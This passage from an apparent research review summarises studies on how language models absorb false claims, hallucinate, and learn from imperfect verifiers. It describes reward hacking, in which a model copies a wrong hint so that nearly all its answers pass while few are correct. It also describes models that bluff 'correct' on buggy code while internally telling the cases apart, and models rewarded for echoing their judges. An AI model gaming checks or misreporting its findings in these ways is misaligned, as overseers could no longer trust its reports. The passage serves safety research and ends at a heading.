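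Small models spread some of their probability over strings that never appeared in training, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test on error-free text, the smallest models gave more than a third of the probability to wrong answers, while the largest gave them 0.3%.

Correct solutions had no advantage at any size over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes their slight disadvantage to length. The models read and wrote one character at a time, and the false solutions were 0.58 characters shorter on average. Every extra character multiplies a string's probability by a number below 1. If that number were 0.9, one extra character would turn an even split into 47% for the longer solution and 53% for the shorter one. Comparing only solutions of equal length removes about half of the shortfall (last column of the table). The rest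 may reflect weak arithmetic, since a model that can't work out the correct answer also scores below 50%. In the second set of problems, the equal-length shares were all within a percentage point of 50%.

When false solutions follow a consistent rule, models prefer whichever rule is more common in the training text. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. (A pairwise test is fair here because there is only one false string.) Krestnikov found no preference for the true version in ordinary text either. Models trained on a mixture of Wikipedia paragraphs and copies with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" preferred the original paragraph in 46 to 49% of comparisons.

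The kind of error made more difference to what the models wrote. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote solutions by choosing the most probable character at each step, they got 53% of the problems right after training with random errors and 36% after training with the false rule. Random errors split their half of the probability among many strings, as with the seven wrong years for the bridge, so the correct answer can be the most probable even if the model has no bias toward correct answers.

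### Compression and predictability

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper attributed the advantage of correct solutions over random errors to compression. One compact rule produces all the correct solutions, whereas random errors must each be stored separately, so a learner with a simplicity bias should favour the rule. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm this explanation and now withdraws it because neither did.

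In the first, the number of false rules rose from one to ten, and a randomly chosen one applied to each problem. Correct solutions were preferred in 47% of pairwise comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the correct solutions' share of the total probability was 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7%, respectively. The preference rose because the probability of wrong solutions was split among more strings, leaving less for each.

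The second experiment used a single false rule that added an offset to a product, and varied the number of different offsets from 1 to 64. A rule with more offsets takes longer to describe, so models should have favoured the truth more strongly as the number of offsets grew. But in models with 86 million parameters, the share of correct solutions fell from 55.6% with one offset to 51.3% with 64.

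That 55.6% is also an exception to the finding about consistent errors, because a rule with a single offset is consistent. Correct solutions held an advantage over it at every model size, up to about 63% in the smaller models, even though correct and incorrect solutions matched in length. The advantage may arise because the rule falsified only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So we can't conclude that training never filters out a consistent error.

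Another experiment varied the rule for choosing wrong answers in the text but kept the same set of about 17 or 18 possible errors per problem. In one condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, a rule that a model can learn because the digit is in the problem. In others, the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on a calculation with all the numbers, which no model learned. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems were new to them.

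| What determines the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5–56.8% |
| A calculation that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| The sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| One digit | 43.1–44.7% |

So the correct answer became less likely when the model could learn to predict which error would appear. It was still more likely than that particular error, with about 65% of their combined probability at 474 million parameters. A share below 50% may therefore reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a move towards the false system, and the saved results can't separate these explanations. The groups also trained on different problems, and most of the results above a billion parameters come from two runs each.

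This single-author preprint covers models far smaller than commercial ones and deals almost entirely with synthetic mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. The negative results are probably the most reliable part, because Krestnikov was trying to support the opposite conclusion. They suggest that a model trained on contradictory text has little protection against an error that people repeat in the same form.

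### Learning which sources to trust

A person who reads two accounts that are each consistent but contradict each other can still consider their sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do something similar. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them, for example that "xyz" was a queen. Separate documents defined each alias by naming the person, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

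In a second stage, the model trained only on correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new people, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 random starts. This difference did not show in the training loss, because the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well.

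The effect seems to arise from how gradient steps on different documents interact. After the first stage, a step that made a definition more probable was more closely aligned with a step that made the matching answers more probable if the definition had the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. They also trained probes to detect, from the model's internal state during a question, which tag the alias had come with, but the probes failed in the standard setup. The source therefore probably affects how the model learns a claim during training, and the model doesn't look it up when answering.

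A model's learned trust in a tag can override the evidence. When the tags were right about reliability 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied more on a false definition with the good tag than on a true one with the bad tag.

The exception was direct questions about who an alias referred to, where definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, although the reliable tag did work better when they ran the two stages together. They reproduced the basic effect in other language models and in a small image network, and it grew with model size, but all their datasets were artificial.

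Slocum and colleagues found much less sensitivity to sources when they planted false claims with synthetic documents. The model accepted a claim just as strongly whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance somewhat on some tests, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic. Making the documents agree with one detailed account of a world in which the claim is true helped substantially, as did stating the claim clearly. Making the documents more realistic helped far less, even though the originals contained obvious flaws such as unfilled "name here" placeholders.

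These findings can both be right. The tags were perfectly reliable within the training data, and following them helped the model predict other documents. A respected name in a synthetic article only looks credible. Slocum's documents for each claim also all agreed, so the model had no conflicts that a source's reputation could help resolve. With 40,000 documents supporting each claim, a small effect of reputation might not have shown up anyway. Neither experiment establishes how much a model learns to trust sources in ordinary web text, where they disagree and have long records.

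### How deep a planted claim goes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model applied each planted claim broadly, held to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents real knowledge. They tested how broadly the model applied a claim with practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough estimates several steps away from the claim. For instance, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should expect a bakery's ovens to wear out differently and adjust its estimate of the maintenance budget. When the total was fixed at 40,000 documents, including more kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its indirect use of the claim.

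Models usually began to accept a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Claims that contradicted basic science took more documents, and acceptance of them stayed fragile. Models accepted a false claim more firmly when the original model had given it a higher probability, which explained around 60% of the variation on most measures.

The challenges included telling the model that its training had just taught it something false and that it should reason from first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. Slocum and colleagues also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, after which it began to repeat itself. None of their methods for extending its reasoning consistently reduced belief in the planted claims. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F,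 but it still settled on 450°F. Extra computation can expose a contradiction between beliefs, but exposing it does not determine which belief the model gives up.

The internal evidence is harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe classified most planted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from a persuasive instruction. So Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained stricter probes to look for any difference between true and false claims that held across subjects. These probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Identifying a claim as false doesn't prove that the model doubts it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probes may have picked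 up on that.

### Claims stated in the prompt

Persuasive instructions produced weak beliefs in those tests, but training can make a model more likely to believe claims in its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim inside a "facts" tag. They then put new false claims in the tag and measured how often the model relied on a claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

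The model had learned to treat any claim that appeared in a certain place as established, even one it had never seen. This resembles the trust in Krasheninnikov's tags, except that it takes effect as the model reads, without further training.

Belief produced by the tag was weaker than belief from documents about a single claim. When a user twice objected that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the model backed down more often than one fine-tuned on that claim. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate reached only about 0.6 after training on 4,000 claims. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the tag about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses followed the tag without citing it, which looks more like obedience than belief.

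Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into the words they push it towards producing. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more with a false claim than with no claim. In the trained model, they came up no more with a false claim in the tag than with true statements. This supports the behavioural evidence, although the method would miss doubt that isn't expressed in such words.

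The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag, even in the written reasoning. Belief rates rose on most tests. But the reward targeted nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures. The researchers acknowledge that the model may therefore have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before.

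### Rare facts and confident guesses

Models also state falsehoods that they did not learn from any text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A belief should stay the same across attempts, so the model seems to have had no belief about this birthday, yet it answered as if it did.

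Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the text contained no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the share of observations seen exactly once as the chance that the next one will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text well will produce such statements about as often, and a guess at the date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Santosh Vempala first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

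The newer paper derives the result from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true ones drawn from the text's distribution, and half are random falsehoods. To use a language model as the judge, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where *E* is the set of possible false statements and *V* the set of valid ones. Then

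$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates false statements, err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate as a judge, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text. In the birthday example, a judge that rejects every unfamiliar birthday wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements, which make up half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.1. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003. The rate at which the model generates false statements must therefore be at least about 0.197 − δ.

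Pretraining tends to make δ small. But a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and it escapes the bound because its probabilities are so unlike those of the text that δ is large. So the theorem shows that a model will hallucinate if it imitates its text well, not that every language model must. It doesn't settle whether later training can teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues note that several such training methods reduce hallucination, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, but still does.

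Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday scores 0.003 points on average, which is more than zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know, and developers who optimise for these scores will favour the guesser. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh so many benchmarks that penalise caution, so they want the main benchmarks to change their grading.

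In a talk on this work, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) proposes giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%, and with three points, when it is above 75%. Developers can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, provided that the verifier can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

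## What reinforcement learning teaches when the checker misses errors

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the verifier detects them, and most verifiers miss some. Suppose a fixed verifier passes all correct answers and some wrong ones, such as faulty code that works on the few inputs the verifier tests. The correct answers and the wrong ones that pass earn the same reward, so how often the trained model gives each kind depends on the starting model and how training changes it.

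### The ideal optimum keeps the original mix

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes an error that the checker accepts 10% of the time and gives a rejected answer the other 50%. If training penalises drift from the starting model, the ideal result follows the same formula as choice when acquiring information is penalised. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of drift, the formula multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by *e*², or about 7.4, and leaves the weight of rejected answers unchanged. Once the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the model gives correct answers 70% of the time, accepted errors 18% and rejected answers 12%. Both kinds of accepted answer have become more common, but there are still four correct answers for each accepted error. A weaker penalty removes more of the rejected answers without changing that ratio.

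*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this optimum as a filter and uses it as a baseline. If training reached it, the model would keep the starting model's accepted errors in their original proportions.

Totals over many questions can hide this. Suppose a model passes 80% of the time on an easy question, where 5% of its passing answers are wrong, and 20% of the time on a hard one, where half are wrong. Over both questions, 14% of passing answers are wrong. With a very weak penalty, the ideal model passes almost every time on both, and the figure rises to 27.5%, even though the share of passing answers that are wrong hasn't changed on either question. Li and colleagues therefore compute this share for each question and then average the shares.

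### Why training departs from the baseline

Real training takes small gradient steps, often with little or no penalty. Suppose the model in the first example has one adjustable score for each kind of answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. A gradient step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward, which is 0.5. The correct answer's score therefore rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the accepted error's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, both multiplied by the learning rate. The correct answer's score rises more because the model already gives that answer more often. If the model had started with 10% correct answers and 40% accepted errors, the error's score would have risen more.

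Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the general case. (RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against an automatic check.) Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are errors. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, so that each points in the direction that makes its group more common fastest. The log odds of an accepted error against a correct answer then change at the rate

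$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\Big]$$

The term with *q*, called hack bias, is never negative. It exists because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. For example, a coding model might learn to match the outputs that the tests expect. Correct programs show this tendency more than rejected ones do, and programs that simply store the expected outputs show it most.

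With one score per kind of answer, the leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the bracket equals 2*q* − 1. Accepted errors then gain on correct answers only if they make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. The leakage could be different in a network whose parameters serve many purposes. If it were −0.4 and the squared distance were still 2, errors would gain whenever their share exceeded 20%. A larger share also increases the bias, which can make the share grow faster, but the gradients change during training and may reverse the trend.

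Correct answers can become more common even as errors make up a growing share of accepted answers. Suppose the checker accepts 70% of answers instead of 50%, while the share of errors among them rises from 20% to 30%. Correct accepted answers then rise from 40% to 49% of all answers. If the share of errors rises to 50% instead, they fall to 35%. A rise in reward that comes with a fall in correctness is called reward hacking, and in some experiments it has led to misbehaviour well beyond the task. Moya and colleagues saw correctness both rise and fall in simulations with a simple model. When errors started at 10% of accepted answers, correctness improved. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

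They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a wrong hint that ended in the right two digits, so copying the hint always passed. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and answers that it rejected, then trained it with 20 rounds of GRPO. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The error was unusually easy to find because it was in the prompt and the fine-tuning examples included as many accepted errors as correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that reward and correctness can diverge almost completely, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

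### What the training record cannot reveal

The reward in that run gave no sign of trouble. Moya and colleagues prove that even a fuller record, with every prompt, answer, reward, parameter and gradient, isn't enough by itself to find the errors.

Suppose two worlds have the same prompts, verifier, starting parameters and random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The model gives the same first answers in both worlds and the verifier gives them the same rewards, so the first update is the same. Each later step is the same for the same reason, so the two training records are identical. A program that looks for wrongly accepted answers using only the training record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

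Knowing that a verifier makes errors doesn't identify which of the answers it accepted are wrong. Suppose it accepts both 402 and 302 as the answer to 147 + 255, and the record shows only that both passed. Any correction that makes 302 less likely would suppress the right answer if 302 were the sum, and more rewards from the same verifier can't establish which answer is right. For the same reason, a penalty for moving away from the starting model isn't guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers.

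Anyone who can add knows that the answer is 402. The proof covers only monitors that have no information about correctness beyond the rewards, and Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the alternative worlds. A monitor that reads a program and understands what the program should do may catch errors that the tests miss. Its success would depend on that understanding, which more logging couldn't replace.

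### What audits add

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training step. They compute the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the audited errors, remove the part of it that lies along the reward's own gradient, and subtract what remains from the update:

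$$u = -\lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

Here $p_H$ is the probability of the audited errors, $P_\perp$ removes the part along the reward gradient, and λ sets the strength of the correction. To first order, *u* doesn't change how often the verifier accepts an answer, so any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct answers. In a simulation without $P_\perp$, the correction at first reduced correct answers as well.

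In the digit task, the model reached 97.2% correctness with audits of every accepted answer, and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter. The formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the errors the model makes and that the correction is stronger than the pull towards errors. Partial audits can work if a change that suppresses the audited errors also suppresses the others. That was probably easy here, because nearly all the errors came from copying a hint. Mistaken audits weaken the correction, and human auditors can be misled.

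Auditing even a quarter of the accepted answers may take a lot of work. If there are 144,000 questions with eight answers each, and three-quarters of the answers are accepted, it would take 216,000 checks. It would therefore help to know which errors matter most.

### Errors that many questions share

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters if a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many questions or a different one on each. Their model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, multiplied two numbers from 2 to 9. With only 64 questions and 100 possible answers (00 to 99), they could compute the probability of every answer at every step. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one of the 99 wrong answers. This wrong answer was different for each question in one condition and the same for all 64 in another. The verifier's error rate was therefore the same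 in both.

Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong, averaged over questions. After it, that share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one question in 64, but rose to 16.0% when it accepted that answer on every question. Accuracy rose in both cases, from 44.1% to 97.4% in the first and 84.0% in the second.

The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose the verifier accepts 97 as an answer to 3 × 4 but to no other question. Whenever the model answers 97 to another question, it gets a below-average reward, and the update makes 97 less likely for that question and, to some extent, for 3 × 4. If the verifier accepts 97 for every question, training on the other questions no longer makes 97 less likely. To test this explanation, the researchers gave each question its own copy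 of the network, with all copies starting from the same parameters. The share of errors then hardly depended on how many questions shared the same accepted error.

They also derive an approximate rule for this effect. Updates make a wrong answer more likely when the fraction of its probability on questions where the checker accepts it exceeds the model's current pass rate. This fraction gives more weight to questions whose updates strongly affect each other. The pass rate started at about 47.5%, so an error with 60% of its probability on questions where it is accepted would become more likely at first, then less likely once the pass rate rose above 60%. The rule gives only the direction of the change, since other effects in the network were about as large.

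The average of 0.160 is uncertain because the ten random starts behind it ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56. Their median was 0.11, slightly below the starting share, and without the highest run the average would be 0.114. At this learning rate, the experiment shows that training does not suppress a universally shared error, but it does not clearly show that training amplifies it. The share of errors rose much more clearly in other settings. The table shows the average change in that share, measured from each run's starting model.

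| Training method | One question accepts each error | All questions accept the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |

The first row is the main result. Li and colleagues chose its learning rate as a developer without the right answers would, taking the smallest one whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best. When the checker accepted the same error on every question, the learning rate of 0.003 also met that standard, so a run with a few accepted errors and a run dominated by them had nearly the same reward. At still higher learning rates, training amplified even an error that the checker accepted on only one question, and accuracy in that condition collapsed. At every learning rate where training remained stable, the share of errors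 rose with the number of questions on which the checker accepted the same error, but whether it ended above or below its starting point depended on the learning rate.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model brings the result closer to the baseline, which isn't always an improvement. When the checker accepted a different error for each question, a strong penalty cancelled the suppression of errors and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

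These results bear on which errors a developer should fix first. The researchers gave one starting model both a shared error and a separate one for each question, then repaired the verifier in two ways. Each repair removed 64 accepted errors, so counting the verifier's mistakes would not distinguish them. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the repair removed the shared error and 90.9% when it removed the separate ones. The gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. Some of the gap came from differences in how often the starting model made each kind of error, which explained most of it at the lower learning rate.

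Li and colleagues suggest that shared errors may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking. In one study that found inheritance, the errors the checker missed were specific to each programming task. In one that found amplification, the model could edit the test file, a trick that works on every task. This explanation remains a hypothesis based on a tiny network and errors that the researchers planted, and nobody has measured how widely errors were shared in the earlier studies.

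### Random noise and persistent blind spots

Training can produce good models even when the verifier makes many mistakes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they swapped passes and failures for entire groups of answers, selecting each group with a fixed probability. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems using the correct tests.

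Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. With reversals of up to 20%, it stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it was two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20%, for instance, runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

A short calculation explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group reverses every advantage *A*. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is

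$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(-A) = (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

At ε = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong as without noise and points in the same direction. It disappears only at ε = 0.5. Noise applied to individual answers did somewhat more harm. Reversing the results of single answers at a rate of 10% gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.884 without noise, although the lower figure comes from only two runs.

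Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time the model attempted a problem, which they note doesn't represent persistent blind spots. With 20% reversals, a correct program still scores higher than a wrong one four times out of five, so repetition favours the correct program. A verifier with a blind spot gives both the same score however often the problem is repeated. A verifier that makes few mistakes but repeats them can therefore harm training more than one that makes many at random.

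In other runs, language models replaced the tests by predicting whether the code would pass. The best score reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. A model's mistakes are probably less random than coin tosses, which may explain part of the drop. But the smaller judge also made more mistakes, and each result comes from a single run.

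### Paying for a verdict that nobody can check

In the experiments so far, the verifier accepts errors by accident. Training can also reward a claim that the verifier cannot check. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct or buggy. A computer can confirm "buggy" if the model gives a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program fails, but no finite number of tests can confirm "correct". *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward that always gives *b* for "correct" and gives *r* for "buggy" only with a valid counterexample.

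On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An attempt to show the bug earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, so it averages *pr*. GRPO compares the answers in a group, and in any group containing both kinds it favours the attempts when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of their models, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with three billion parameters, started with *p* = 0.735. If *b* = 1, the threshold is *r* = 1/0.735, or about 1.36. With *r* = 1.2, attempts average 0.88, so in a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the average advantage is +0.06 for bluffs and −0.06 for attempts. With *r* = 1.6, attempts average 1.18, and with *r* = 4.1, they average 3.01.

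We might expect honest reports to disappear at a payoff of 1.2, increase at 1.6 and increase faster at 4.1. The actual runs used *b* = 0.3, but the comparison depends only on the ratio. The table pairs each payoff with the nearest runs, and adds one at *r* = 2.7. Before reinforcement learning, the model reported 66% of the buggy programs in a held-out set as buggy and 80% of the correct ones as correct.

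| *r* when *b* = 1 | *pr*/*b* | Nearest runs, *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs reported at the end | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 and 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.7 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 4.1 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

The collapse at the lowest payoff fits the simple comparison. The comparison doesn't predict the model's behavior at 1.25, where it reported 26% of the bugs after 10 steps and none after 30, then recovered to 39% by step 100. At 3.00 the model reported nearly every bug but also called more than half of the correct programs buggy. A second code model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed the same pattern. Each setting had only one run per model.

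### The early dip and the upper limit

The dip comes from the correct programs, which make up half of the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing, so the updates favour "correct". Since the same parameters produce all the verdicts, these updates also make the model more likely to call a buggy program correct. Bottman and Oblomkov show that honest reports gain in a given step only when

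$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how many buggy and correct programs, respectively, still get both verdicts. A program that gets each verdict half the time adds 1/4 to the total, and one that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. The coupling *s* measures how strongly an update on correct programs affects the verdict on buggy ones. At the start, this condition requires *pr*/*b* to be about 2.1.

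The payoffs *r* = 1.6 and *r* = 1.25 both fall between 1 and 2.1, so honest reports decline at first. The model soon calls nearly all the correct programs correct. Every answer in those groups then earns the same reward, so the groups stop updating the model. As $W_o$ shrinks, the required payoff falls towards 1, and honest reports can recover if the model still makes any. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training at *r* = 1.25, the model reported 92% of the bugs after 10 steps instead of 26%. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy.

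A similar failure sets the upper limit. A high payoff for finding bugs makes "buggy" more likely on every program, including correct ones. The updates on correct programs counteract this, but when *pr*/*b* exceeds about 2.15 to 2.2, the updates on buggy programs outweigh them. With *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.735, the limit is an *r* of roughly 2.9 to 3.0, well below the payoff of 4.1. Almost no payoff therefore increases honest reports from the first step without also increasing false alarms.

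### Learning to find the evidence in time

The threshold also moves because the success rate can improve. With *r* = 1.2, attempts would earn more reward than bluffs if the model raised its success rate from 0.735 to above 0.83. But it can practise only by making attempts, and the updates are making attempts rarer, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race.

The experiment used a logic task in which a model must say whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. The model earns a reward of *b* for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. It earns *r* for claiming that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only if it gives a complete list of what does. As a control, the experiment used a lottery that rewarded the second claim at random, with a probability equal to the starting success rate. The two rewards have the same average value at the start, but the lottery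 gives no extra reward for getting better.

At a *pr*/*b* of 0.95, all four models trained with the real check lost many of their honest answers and then recovered, ending at 68 to 85%, while all four lottery models collapsed. The checked models' success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio above 1. At 0.93, one of two checked models recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did. A reward slightly below the threshold can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on chance during training.

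A model's earlier training also affects how honestly it ends up answering. On a harder version of the task, three models trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start ended with 20 to 47% honest answers. The researchers trained another model first with a reward only for valid evidence, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched it to the same reward as the other three. In three runs, it ended with 78 to 82% honest answers. The final reward was identical, so the difference came from what the model had already learned.

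### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Scoring that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*k* for an error has the same structure, but here the guaranteed score comes from "I don't know". Adding *k* to every score doesn't affect comparisons within a group, so abstaining in effect gets *k* for certain, while answering gets 1 + *k* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70.1% of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

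| Penalty *k* | Accuracy at which answering pays | Held-out problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 97–99% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 1% or less |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.9 because its accuracy rose past 75% within 40 steps, as in the race with the logic task. At a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy also improved, but the model stopped answering before its accuracy reached 90%.

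Ideally, such a penalty would make a model answer the questions it is likely to get right and abstain on the others, but training mostly changed how often the model answered. At a penalty of 9.4, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems it had solved too rarely to justify an answer. It was somewhat selective at 2.9, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest. These results come from one small model with one or two runs per penalty, but they suggest that the right scoring rule doesn't by itself teach a model to judge each question separately.

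### What remains after honest reports collapse

A model that calls every program correct might have lost the ability to recognise bugs, or it might recognise them and still call the program correct. Bottman and Oblomkov tested these possibilities in the logic task. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a linear probe to read from the model's internal activity whether a conclusion followed. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to ten models whose honest answers had collapsed.

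Given one conclusion that followed and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time. The models' internal states therefore still distinguished the two, even though reinforcement learning had changed the models' answers. But training had also shifted the internal states for conclusions that didn't follow. With its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55 to 98% of these conclusions as following, in line with the models' answers. In the models that remained honest or recovered, the same cutoff was still at least 91% accurate.

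Bottman and Oblomkov take this as evidence that the collapsed models were bluffing. The ranking shows that the models kept the information needed for a true report. It is less clear whether they still believed the truth, because a belief should also affect what a model does, and this information no longer determined the verdict. To find out, researchers could test whether the collapsed models still use the information in other tasks, where a false verdict is not rewarded.

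## Why a model may learn to report what its judge believes

Random mistakes in grading partly cancel out over a long training run, but a judge who knows less than the model makes mistakes in a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose a model correctly works out that a contract clause is void, for a reason its human judges have never heard of. They mark this answer wrong every time, and they give full marks to a model that answers with whatever they would conclude. On questions the judges get right, that model gives the same answers as a truthful one.

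### The guarded diamond

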